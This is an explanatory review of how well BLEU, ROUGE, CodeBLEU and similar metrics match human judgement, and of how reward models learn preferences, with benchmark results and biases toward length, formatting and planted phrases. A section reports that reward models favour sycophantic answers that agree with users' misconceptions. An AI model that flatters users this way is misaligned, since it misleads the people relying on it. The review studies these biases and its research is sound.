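In 2024, Zhang and colleagues collected human ratings of GPT-3's summaries of articles from well-known news datasets. Oliva and colleagues report that the correlations between metrics and ratings varied considerably with the dataset and the reference summaries. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the references with new ones by freelance writers, ROUGE-L scores matched human ratings of faithfulness to the article more closely, so the original references had caused some of the earlier disagreement. But few evaluations have the budget to commission new references, and better references don't solve the problem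 of swapped facts.

Peyrard (2019) found that versions of ROUGE were less consistent with one another on highly rated summaries than on average ones. Human raters are therefore hardest to replace when judging good summaries, which are now the norm.

### Two tests of metrics for code

Ren and colleagues reported some of the highest correlations in this field when they introduced CodeBLEU, which adds syntax and data flow to BLEU. They had ten judges who knew Java and C# rate programs from 1 to 5, then compared each system's average rating with its average score.

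| Task | BLEU | Identical to reference | CodeBLEU | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java from a description | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 | 4 |
| Translating Java to C# | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 4 |
| Repairing bugs in Java | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 3 |

Each of these Pearson correlations is calculated over only three or four systems. One of the four translation "systems" was a group of human programmers, and the judges rated only 50 samples for each task. With four systems, the standard approximation gives even a correlation of 0.967 a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.999. With three, the approximation doesn't work. The results therefore show little more than that both scores rose with the human ratings on these systems, and they cannot show that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU.

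The largest difference in the table, on bug repair, is also inconsistent with the average scores the paper lists for each system. For the three repair systems, BLEU was 90.35, 91.40 and 92.80, and the human ratings were 1.378, 1.545 and 2.022. These averages give a correlation of 0.982, not the published 0.923, and the higher figure would put BLEU slightly ahead of CodeBLEU. The other eight correlations match the published averages to within 0.002, so this one may be a simple mistake.

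For bug repair, the score that followed human judgement most closely was the strictest one, the share of outputs identical to the reference. Ren and colleagues explain that there is usually only one way to make a small repair, and that the judges rated the outputs with that repair in mind. Comparing an output with the reference is then almost the same as checking whether it is correct. There are many more ways to write a function from a description, and for that task the share of identical outputs followed human judgement least closely of the three scores.

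Ren and colleagues used the same ratings to choose CodeBLEU's recommended weights, which raised the correlations to 0.981, 0.975 and 0.980. An improvement of at most 0.005 on the data used to choose the weights is not evidence that those weights would work better on other data.

Evtikhiev and colleagues asked whether people would agree when a metric puts one model ahead of another. They used two collections of Python tasks. CoNaLa consists of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, mostly with one-line answers, and five models answered 472 of them. The HearthStone tasks require a model to write a class describing a card from the game of that name. This collection has 66 test cards, and only two models were available for it.

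The paper's methods section gives the number of people who graded the CoNaLa answers as 16, but its introduction gives it as 12. The graders, who were software engineering researchers, rated how helpful each answer was from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 4 ("very helpful"). Each answer received an average of about 4.5 grades. Four people graded all the HearthStone classes. The paper doesn't test the metrics on single answers, because Mathur and colleagues had argued that this takes at least 15 grades per output.

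The clearest failure was BLEU's scoring of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. On a scale of 0 to 100, people gave Codex 59.9 and the next best model 40.1, but their BLEU scores were 33.0 and 33.1. CodeBLEU ranked Codex first, but its scores for the three models in the middle, which people rated at 26.7, 35.2 and 40.1, did not differ significantly.

Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones. This gave them more than 3,000 pairs for CoNaLa and more than 400 for HearthStone. For each pair, they tested whether the metric and the human grades led to the same conclusion: the first model is better, the second is better, or there is no significant difference.

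The table shows how often the verdicts differed. The first three columns of figures cover CoNaLa pairs whose metric scores differed significantly, grouped by the size of the difference in points.

| Metric | 2 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | Over 10 points | All CoNaLa pairs | All HearthStone pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 16.5% | 62.5% |
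| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.5% | 28.3% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be trusted with 95% confidence only if the lead is at least 5 points on CoNaLa or 2 points on HearthStone. They recommend chrF as the standard metric for code, although ROUGE-L did better on HearthStone. CodeBLEU did no better than metrics designed for ordinary text. Its high error rate on HearthStone comes mostly from pairs whose CodeBLEU scores did not differ significantly but whose human ratings did.

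The two thresholds are too low for BLEU. On CoNaLa, BLEU still disagreed with human graders on 12% of pairs whose BLEU scores differed by 5 to 10 points, so it needs a gap of about 10 points to be reliable. On HearthStone, it was wrong about 27% of the time even when the gap was over 4 points. For example, one of the two original HearthStone models led the other by 5.3 BLEU points, a significant difference, but the graders' scores of 68.2 and 65.5 were too close to show which was better. With 66 cards and four graders, though, the human test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

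The artificial models are the weakest part of the study. They share most of their answers with the model they came from, so 3,000 pairs contain much less information than 3,000 independent comparisons would. They were also made by replacing a model's worst answers with another model's best, which isn't how real models improve. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the Codex result doesn't depend on the artificial models.

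The two papers' data differ less than their conclusions suggest. Applying Ren and colleagues' method to the five original CoNaLa models gives a Pearson correlation of 0.85 for BLEU, 0.89 for CodeBLEU, 0.94 for ROUGE-L and over 0.99 for chrF. Researchers could easily have presented 0.85 as a good result for BLEU, even though BLEU scored the best model no higher than the second-best.

Evtikhiev and colleagues cite studies of related tasks whose findings are closer to their own view. Tran and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.583 between BLEU and human ratings of programs translated between programming languages. Roy and colleagues (2021) studied short English descriptions of Java code and found that no metric was reliable when two systems' scores differed by less than 2 points. Whatever the size of the difference, BLEU was the most likely metric to show an improvement that people did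 not see.

### Comments on other people's code

The lowest correlations come from code review, in which programmers comment on a colleague's changes before these are added to a project. Several tools now write such comments automatically. In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1,291 human reviewers' comments as references and collected four tools' comments on the same code. Three of the researchers graded all 5,164 generated comments from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 5 (identical to it).

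The Spearman correlation with these grades was 0.22 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE. METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, had a correlation of 0.21.

Two examples show why. One reviewer wrote "We don't need super here", and a tool wrote "Unnecessary call to super". The two comments make the same point, and the graders gave the generated one a 4, but its BLEU score was 17.5 out of 100. For another piece of code, the reviewer wrote only "swallow?", asking whether the program should ignore an error. The tool wrote "stringbuilder?", which is unrelated. The graders gave it the lowest grade, but its BLEU score was 70.7 because one of its two tokens, the question mark, matched, and a single token can decide the score of a comment this short.

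The median BLEU score rose with the grade, from 1.9 for comments graded 1 to 8.6 for those graded 4. But the ranges overlapped so much that no one could work out a comment's grade from its score.

The correlation of 0.22 understates how well BLEU follows the graders, because about 91% of the generated comments received the lowest grade. The graders treated these 4,690 comments as equally bad, but BLEU gives nearly every one a slightly different score, and those differences lower Spearman's ρ. Even a metric that ranked every higher-graded comment above every lower-graded one would reach only about 0.50 if it never gave two comments the same score. BLEU's correlation is less than half of that maximum, which is still poor. Comparing vectors from a text-embedding model, which produces one vector for a whole comment, gave a correlation of 0.38. Jiang and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the comments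 on the same five-point scale and got 0.47. ChatGPT could give many comments the same grade, so the limit of 0.50 doesn't apply to it and its lead over the embedding model is hard to interpret.

The grades also don't measure whether a comment was useful, because the graders compared each one with the reference without looking at the code. If a tool had found a real bug that the human reviewer missed, its comment would have received a 1. Grading by similarity to the reference should have helped the overlap metrics, which also measure that similarity, but they still did badly.

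### Why the figures differ

Most of the gap between 0.97 and 0.22 comes from averaging. Ren and colleagues averaged each system's scores over hundreds of programs, while Jiang and colleagues compared single comments, some of them one word long. In WMT25, BLEU's agreement with human judgement is likewise higher for systems (0.770) than for segments (0.543) on the same translations. Averaging probably also explains why Tran and colleagues' 0.583 is so far below the 0.940 Ren and colleagues reported for a similar task.

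The spread of quality among the systems matters almost as much. CoNaLa's weakest model scored 8.7 out of 100 with the graders, and any metric could easily identify it. BLEU's correlation with the graders' scores is 0.85 across all five models, 0.78 without the weakest, and 0.61 without the two weakest. The HearthStone models were all of similar quality, and BLEU disagreed with the graders on 45% of pairs, compared with 18% for CoNaLa. Oliva and colleagues cite a similar finding by Novikova and colleagues (2017), that overlap metrics could pick out poor systems but struggled to separate medium ones from good ones. Including a few old, weak models in a validation will therefore make a metric look more useful than it is for choosing between current ones.

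The number and quality of references also matter. Most of the code and review tasks here had only one reference, so a correct output in different words got little credit. Reference quality matters more as the outputs improve. When people rated the professional reference translations alongside the machine ones at WMT25, the English-to-Russian reference came only 9th to 11th out of 19. Lavie and colleagues compared three language pairs that had weak references like this one with five where the reference came first. BLEU's system-level agreement with people was 0.15 lower on the pairs with weak references, and chrF and BERTScore fell by about as much, but COMET-22 fell by only 0.04. Several language models that scored translations without a reference agreed with people more on those pairs, by up to 0.20.

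Three language pairs are not many, and they may differ from the other five in more than their references. But one would expect the drop, given how BLEU works. If a translation is already better than its reference, improving it further will often move it away from the reference's wording and so lower its BLEU score.

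## How does a reward model learn preferences, and how accurate is it?

A reward model learns from pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred outputs higher. The best published results on RewardBench 2, a 2025 test, are around 86 out of 100, where guessing would get 25 on most tasks. But several well-known reward models choose the right answer less than half the time when the wrong answer is better formatted.

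### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two replies and a label. For the question about removing duplicates from a Python list, the label would mark the correct `dict` reply as better than the friendlier `set` reply.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start from a language model that can already hold a conversation. They keep the part that turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers, and add a linear layer that multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results. The model then outputs this sum, the reward, instead of predicting the next word.

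To connect that number to the labels, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If two outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is better is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the output with the better label. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

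If the `dict` reply scores 1.2 and the `set` reply 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so P is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. With the two scores swapped, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training on a pair raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − P, so the swapped pair would have more than twice the effect. A pair whose preferred reply already leads by five points has almost no effect.

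The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss also wouldn't change if the model added five points to every reply to one prompt. A score of 1.2 for a Python answer and 0.9 for a medical answer therefore doesn't show that the Python answer is better, and no particular score means "good enough".

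The difference between two outputs' scores gives the predicted chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. A lead of 0.8 means a 69% chance, and a lead of 1.6 means an 83% chance. The formula also assumes that these differences add up, so if A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, A must lead C by 1.6, even if raters would actually choose C over A.

### Ratings, written verdicts and prompted judges

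A developer can also train a model to reproduce ratings. If a rater gave an answer 4 out of 5 and the model predicts 3.4, the squared error is 0.36, and training lowers the average of these errors. COMET, a translation metric, learns this way. A score of 4 then means the same thing for every prompt, provided the raters use the scale the same way. Some people rarely give a 5, but that habit cancels out when the same person compares two outputs.

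*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM, which learned from absolute ratings of several qualities and, when it came out, led the first version of RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a pairwise model of the same size. The two models' training data also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings instead of pairs.

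Generative reward models write an analysis of the outputs and then name the better one. Developers commonly train them by rewarding every verdict that matches the label. An LLM judge does the same task with only instructions. Both can work through a calculation before they decide, and a reader can inspect their reasons, unlike with a model that gives only a score. They are slower, though, and if they compare both outputs at once, the order of the outputs can affect the verdict.

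Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether order affects verdicts by presenting the same outputs in two orders. A judge built on the general model Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 21.9% of the items. A Skywork reward model of about the same size changed its verdict on only 0.2%, because it scores each output separately. The judge had to answer in at most 64 tokens and without reasoning first, so judges in other set-ups may be less affected by order.

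### The tasks in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In all but one category, each prompt comes with one right output and three wrong ones. The scorer gets credit only if it ranks the right one first, so the chance level is 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a good score.

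The exception is Ties, where questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. The scorer has to place every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers.

The table shows what each category tests and how well three scorers did. Skywork-V2-40M, which has 8 billion parameters, is the version of Liu and colleagues' reward model trained on the most data. INF-ORM is an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model used as a judge.

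| Category | What the right output does | Skywork-V2-40M | INF-ORM | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | avoids invented facts and other basic errors | 87.9 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 67.8 | 41.9 | 61.9 |
| Math | reaches the correct solution | 83.1 | 69.9 | 89.8 |
| Safety | complies or refuses as appropriate | 97.3 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
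| Focus | stays on the question | 99.2 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Ties | is any of several right answers | 83.9 | 86.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 86.5 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

Safety and Focus are close to solved, while precise instructions remain the hardest category. Most of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' list score below 55 on it, even though a few lines of code can check, for example, whether a text contains the letter u. Malik and colleagues used such programs to find the right outputs. The category has only 160 prompts, so a score of 67.8 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the order of the top models is uncertain.

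Math is also hard for reward models, and their accuracy on it seems to depend a good deal on what the underlying language model has already learned. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored higher on math than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

The Factuality labels are less reliable than the others. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each output and kept the outputs on which both models agreed, with spot checks by people. A high Factuality score therefore partly reflects agreement with other models.

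### Scores in 2026

Overall scores have risen little since Liu and colleagues reported 86.5 in July 2025. In October 2026, Nandakishore found that a model from the Skywork-V2 family still ranked highest among open reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that output only a score.

The newer results come mostly from giving general models better instructions. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the general model Qwen3.5-27B a library of rubrics, checklists and checking programs, from which it fetched what each prompt required. It scored 85.0, or 86.0 when the library included material prepared for the individual prompts. The same model scored 81.1 with an ordinary judging prompt and 77.7 with the resources pasted into that prompt. RM-R1 and RRM-32B, two models trained specifically to write verdicts, scored about 70.

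Rubrics help most with precise instructions. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 in that category, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork reward model. But on Safety the judge scored only 72.4, compared with 96.7 for the Skywork model, which its developers had trained on preference data made for safety.

Scores labelled "RewardBench 2" are not always comparable. Nandakishore left out Ties and found that the Skywork model picked the right output from four in 87.6% of cases. When he split each set of four into three pairs, the same model scored 95.0%. The score rose because a model that rates one wrong output above the right one fails the whole choice of four, but only one of the three pairs. Random guessing also gets 50% of pairs right, compared with 25% of choices from four, so 90% on pairs is a weaker result than it sounds.

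A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in score from about 80 to over 90 on the first RewardBench didn't reliably lead to better results on seven newer tests. Of the top 20 models on that benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Length, formatting and a confident tone

A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that tends to appear in the answers raters prefer. If raters usually choose the longer answer because it is more complete, length alone predicts their choice fairly well, and the model may come to reward padding. Researchers have found the same problem with headings and bold text, an assertive tone, and agreement with the user.

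RM-Bench, another test from 2024, measures how polish affects a reward model's accuracy. As *RightDiff* (2026) explains, one output in each pair contains a deliberately inserted error. The correct output is more polished in the Easy pairs, the two are similar in style in the Normal pairs, and the flawed output is more polished in the Hard pairs. The first row below comes from *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and the others from Liu and colleagues. Figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

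| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with Skywork's earlier data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-V2-40M on Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The Gemma model's accuracy falls 45 points between Easy and Hard, to 42.4%, although the errors to detect are the same. That is below the 50% expected from guessing. The last three models all build on Llama 3.1 8B. The oldest was trained on 80,000 pairs and the other two on at least 26 million filtered pairs, so better data seems to remove most of the bias. Size helps much less, as the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM gets only 54.0% of the Hard pairs right.

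Length is the easiest of these features to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters in each response, along with paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Nandakishore found that when the shorter answer was right, the Qwen3-8B judge chose the longer, wrong answer in 34% of pairs and the Skywork reward model did so in 8%. His figures imply that the judge erred about half as often when the longer answer was right.

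Reward models can also favour shorter answers. Yang and colleagues found that their standard reward model gave lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems, even though all the solutions were correct. This finding is harder to interpret because they averaged scores over different problems, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores comparable between problems. Longer solutions may also come from harder problems.

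In their other experiment, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and to 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair began with the phrase, it was the preferred one about 16 times out of 17. A model that scored answers only on whether they had the phrase would minimise its loss by giving those that did an extra ln 16, or about 2.8, points. That is more than three times the gap between the two Python replies above. In the test set, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard reward model got 59.2% of those pairs right, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data.

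Yang and colleagues also tried splitting the model's internal representation in two. One part predicts the reward, while training removes from the other part anything that would help predict the reward, so that features like length can end up there. This version lost only 1.7 points. Natural biases are subtler than a planted phrase, so the method may not work as well on them.

### Agreement with the user

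Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. To measure this, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes prompts that contain a misconception and generates 64 answers that agree with it and 64 that correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a substantial share of the prompts.

Telling the labeller to avoid sycophancy may not stop a reward model from rewarding it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled the pairs under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for separate behaviours. The weight for sycophancy still came out positive, so sycophancy raised the reward. Having separate weights made the problem visible, and the researchers could fix it by forbidding positive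 weights for undesirable behaviours.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another, because the features that biased models reward tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if developers penalise length, the model is likely to rely more on sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

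Some biases are harder to identify in advance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models score responses higher when they are written in the style of particular model families, and suggests that this happens because public preference data contains many outputs from those families. A simple correction can't remove this bias because the style is mixed up with the content.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

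Some reward models write out their reasoning, so researchers can check the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how often such a model chooses the right answer for a wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the model compares a sympathetic answer with a cold, clinical one. The model correctly chose the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason was that the answer used a bulleted list.

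Lai and colleagues took pairs from three benchmarks and had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each label. Gemini then checked whether other models' explanations named the same decisive differences. The table shows results for HelpSteer3, a benchmark in which people had written comments on the answers.

| Model | Right verdicts | Share of those with a wrong reason | Right verdict and right reason |
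|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |

The five models' verdict accuracies are within 3.4 points of each other, but GPT-5 with thinking was right for the right reason more than twice as often as RRM-32B. On pairs from RewardBench 2, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also had similar accuracy, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but 36.7% and 20.1% of their correct verdicts, respectively, were based on wrong reasons. The two models also led to very different results when used as training signals for another model.

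Training a model only to reach correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded a correct verdict only if the reason was also right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. Letting a model think before answering usually helped too, but not with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose thinking version had 29.5% wrong reasons.

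These percentages depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. Two people can prefer the same answer for different, equally good reasons, so a good explanation may count as wrong because it differs from the reference. Gemini's own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, the lowest of all, means little because Gemini also wrote the reference explanations. Lai and colleagues did check its judgements against those of human annotators, and the gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is probably too large and too consistent to come from the grading alone.

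A reward model that outputs only a score gives no reasoning that people can check. If it gives higher scores to responses with bulleted lists, this shows up only in tests like RM-Bench, which change a response's style but keep its content the same.

### What a preference label records

A label records which of two outputs someone chose, but not why, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they checked the facts. A rater who hasn't used Python much might well choose the `set` reply because it is friendly and includes an explanation. If 70% of raters do so, the loss is lowest when the model scores the `set` reply ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher than the other reply. More labels from similar raters would make the model's estimate of that 70% more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

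Strong judges can also be better at identifying correct answers than at predicting which answers people prefer. Gemini 3 Pro matched the label on 92.0% of Lai and colleagues' pairs from RewardBench 2, where the labels are mostly based on some check of the answer. On PPE-Preference, which records people's choices between chatbot answers, it matched only 62.7%. Some of those choices are surely careless, and others are matters of taste that no judge could predict from the text. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' stated preferences, and the best model scored below 76% in every subject area.

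Labels get better when raters can check the answers. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

- Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points.
- Adding notes on what a good answer to each prompt should do raised it by 1.1.
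- With a full protocol that required a search engine for factual claims and had a language model run any code, the gain was 3.2.

The sets may account for up to 0.6 points of difference, which is too little to explain the last result. Raters could consult language models under the protocol, so some of the gain may come from information from the models rather than from the checking.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding 12 million unfiltered public pairs to their small starting set brought no improvement. For the 40M version of their model, they swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on pairs that their filters had rejected. The average on RewardBench 2 rose from 84.1 to 86.5, which suggests that many labels in public preference data are the wrong way round.

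## Do reward models judge answers better than BLEU and ROUGE?

Reward models usually agree with people more often than BLEU and ROUGE do, but the difference can be small, and in one study of programming answers ROUGE did better. The comparison depends heavily on the reference answers. With five references from leading language models, BLEU agreed with users of a chatbot website on 74.2% of pairs, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed on 76.7%. With a single reference from a very small language model, BLEU did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

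Overlap metrics start with an advantage in these comparisons because they compare each output with a reference answer, while a reward model usually has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Summaries better than their references

In the best-known early comparison, from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected many human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would choose, and then trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored higher. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references and to summaries from much larger models that had only learned to imitate references.

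ROUGE was poor at predicting which of these summaries labellers preferred. It agreed with them on about 57% of pairs from models that had learned only by imitation, and on about 50% of pairs from the model trained with the reward model, which is no better than guessing. The reward models stayed above chance on the second set of pairs. On news articles, which were not in its training data, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

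ROUGE probably declined for the same reason that BLEU did worse with weak reference translations: the outputs had become better than the references.

Stiennon and colleagues also used each score to choose the best of many summaries of the same post. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen with ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen with the reward models.

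Gehrmann points out that the study compared its reward model with ROUGE but not with existing metrics based on meaning. So it shows that a reward model can easily beat a word-overlap metric on Reddit summaries, but a metric trained on human ratings might have come much closer to the reward model's performance.

### Python answers and Stack Overflow votes

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, made a similar comparison for a specialised subject. They collected Python questions from Stack Overflow about how to use particular functions and libraries. They removed all questions and answers that contained images, links or code blocks, partly because they knew of no established way to grade generated code. This left 6,946 text-only entries for training and 1,000 for validation.

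The reward models learned from the votes of Stack Overflow's users, which the researchers converted in two ways:

- **Regression scores.** They divided an answer's votes by the number of answers to the same question, limited the extreme values and rescaled the results. One reward model learned to predict this number.
- **Contrastive scores.** An answer with v votes got log₂(1 + v), rounded up, plus 1 if the person asking had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. An accepted answer with seven votes therefore scored 4, and an unaccepted one with three votes scored 2. The other reward model learned from pairs in which the question's top answer was the preferred one.

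Both reward models were versions of GPT Neo 125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters. The graphics cards had too little memory for the full text of some questions, so the researchers cut parts out.

GPT Neo was then trained with the reward models to write better answers. The average reward rose steadily with the regression model, but training with the contrastive model failed, and GPT Neo began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. The published results therefore use only the regression model.

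To test the automatic scores, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had each version of GPT Neo write ten answers per question. For 100 random questions, they read the answers themselves and marked each one as useful or not. They then ranked the ten answers by each score. If the first useful answer was at rank R, the question counted as 1/R, so second place gave 0.5. A question with no useful answer counted as 0. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank, written MRR@10 for ten answers.

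| Score used for ranking | Base model | After imitating human answers | After training with the regression reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.409 |
| Contrastive reward model | 0.430 | 0.379 | 0.353 |
| BLEU (SacreBLEU) | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| Regression reward model | 0.402 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| BERTScore | 0.291 | 0.340 | 0.330 |

ROUGE-1 did best on the answers from the base model and from the model trained to imitate human answers. The regression reward model came first only on the answers from the model trained with it, where it beat ROUGE-2 by less than 0.01.

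The paper concludes that traditional metrics may not be enough for a field like programming, but its table only partly supports this. BERTScore did badly, and BLEU scored lower than the reward models in five of six comparisons. But ROUGE-1, which is also a traditional metric, scored higher than the reward models in five of six.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk acknowledge that ROUGE did well. They base their conclusion partly on the near-zero rank correlations between some of the scores, but a low correlation between two scores doesn't show which is wrong. The two reward models hardly correlated with each other either, although both were trained on the same votes.

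The test is also too small to rank the scores with any confidence. With 100 questions, the standard error of each figure could be as high as 0.05, about the gap between ROUGE-1 and the better reward model on the base model's answers. The table has no row for random order, which would give an MRR of 0.29 if each question had exactly one useful answer among the ten, and 0.43 if each had two. Some of these scores may therefore be no better than shuffling the answers.

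### What the 95% accuracy measured

The reward models had weak results despite reaching validation accuracies of 93% (regression) and 95% (contrastive). Much of that accuracy may reflect an easier validation task.

Many questions had only one answer, so they provided no pair to learn from. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk therefore had the fine-tuned GPT Neo write 6,872 extra answers, most of which were uninformative or wrong, and added them to 1,804 comparisons between human answers. If each extra answer made one pair, about 79% of the pairs compared a human answer with a generated one.

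If the validation pairs had the same mix, a reward model that always chose the human answer, and guessed when both answers were human, would get about 90% right. To reach 95%, it would need to judge only about 76% of the pairs of human answers correctly. Even those pairs don't resemble the final test, in which the reward models had to find the useful answers among ten from the same small model.

The regression model's 93% accuracy is harder to interpret because a prediction counts as correct if it has the same sign as the target. The generated answers had targets around −0.5, while human answers on Stack Overflow rarely have more downvotes than upvotes. So a model could do very well just by telling human answers from generated ones.

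However, another of the paper's results doesn't fit this explanation. The regression model gave the fine-tuned GPT Neo's answers to the validation questions an average score of +0.13, although it had been trained to give that model's answers negative scores. Perhaps the researchers generated the two sets of answers with different settings. Or perhaps the reward model's validation data contained few generated answers, in which case it could have reached a high accuracy by giving almost everything a positive score. Either way, the 93% accuracy is weak evidence that it could tell a good answer from a plausible but useless one.

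ROUGE needed no such training, because it compared each answer with a human answer to the same question. The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about small reward models trained on improvised data, but it is much weaker evidence about the larger reward models that developers use now.

### BLEU with references from stronger models

Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with a stronger alternative and used much better references. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They excluded ties and very short or very long texts. Leading language models wrote the references, and 889 prompts remained after the researchers dropped those that any of these models had refused to answer.

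The table shows how often each score favoured the answer the user chose. The reward models are two versions of Skywork-Reward from 2024.

| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
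| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section. Chang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 for the NeurIPS conference, but both figures remain, and the text doesn't show which is correct.

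The difference affects how well BLEU compares with the reward model. With 889 pairs, the gap between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, depending on how often the two methods disagree. A 1.4-point lead for the reward model could easily be due to chance, but a 3.4-point lead probably isn't. If 75.6% is correct, the larger reward model also did slightly worse than the smaller one.

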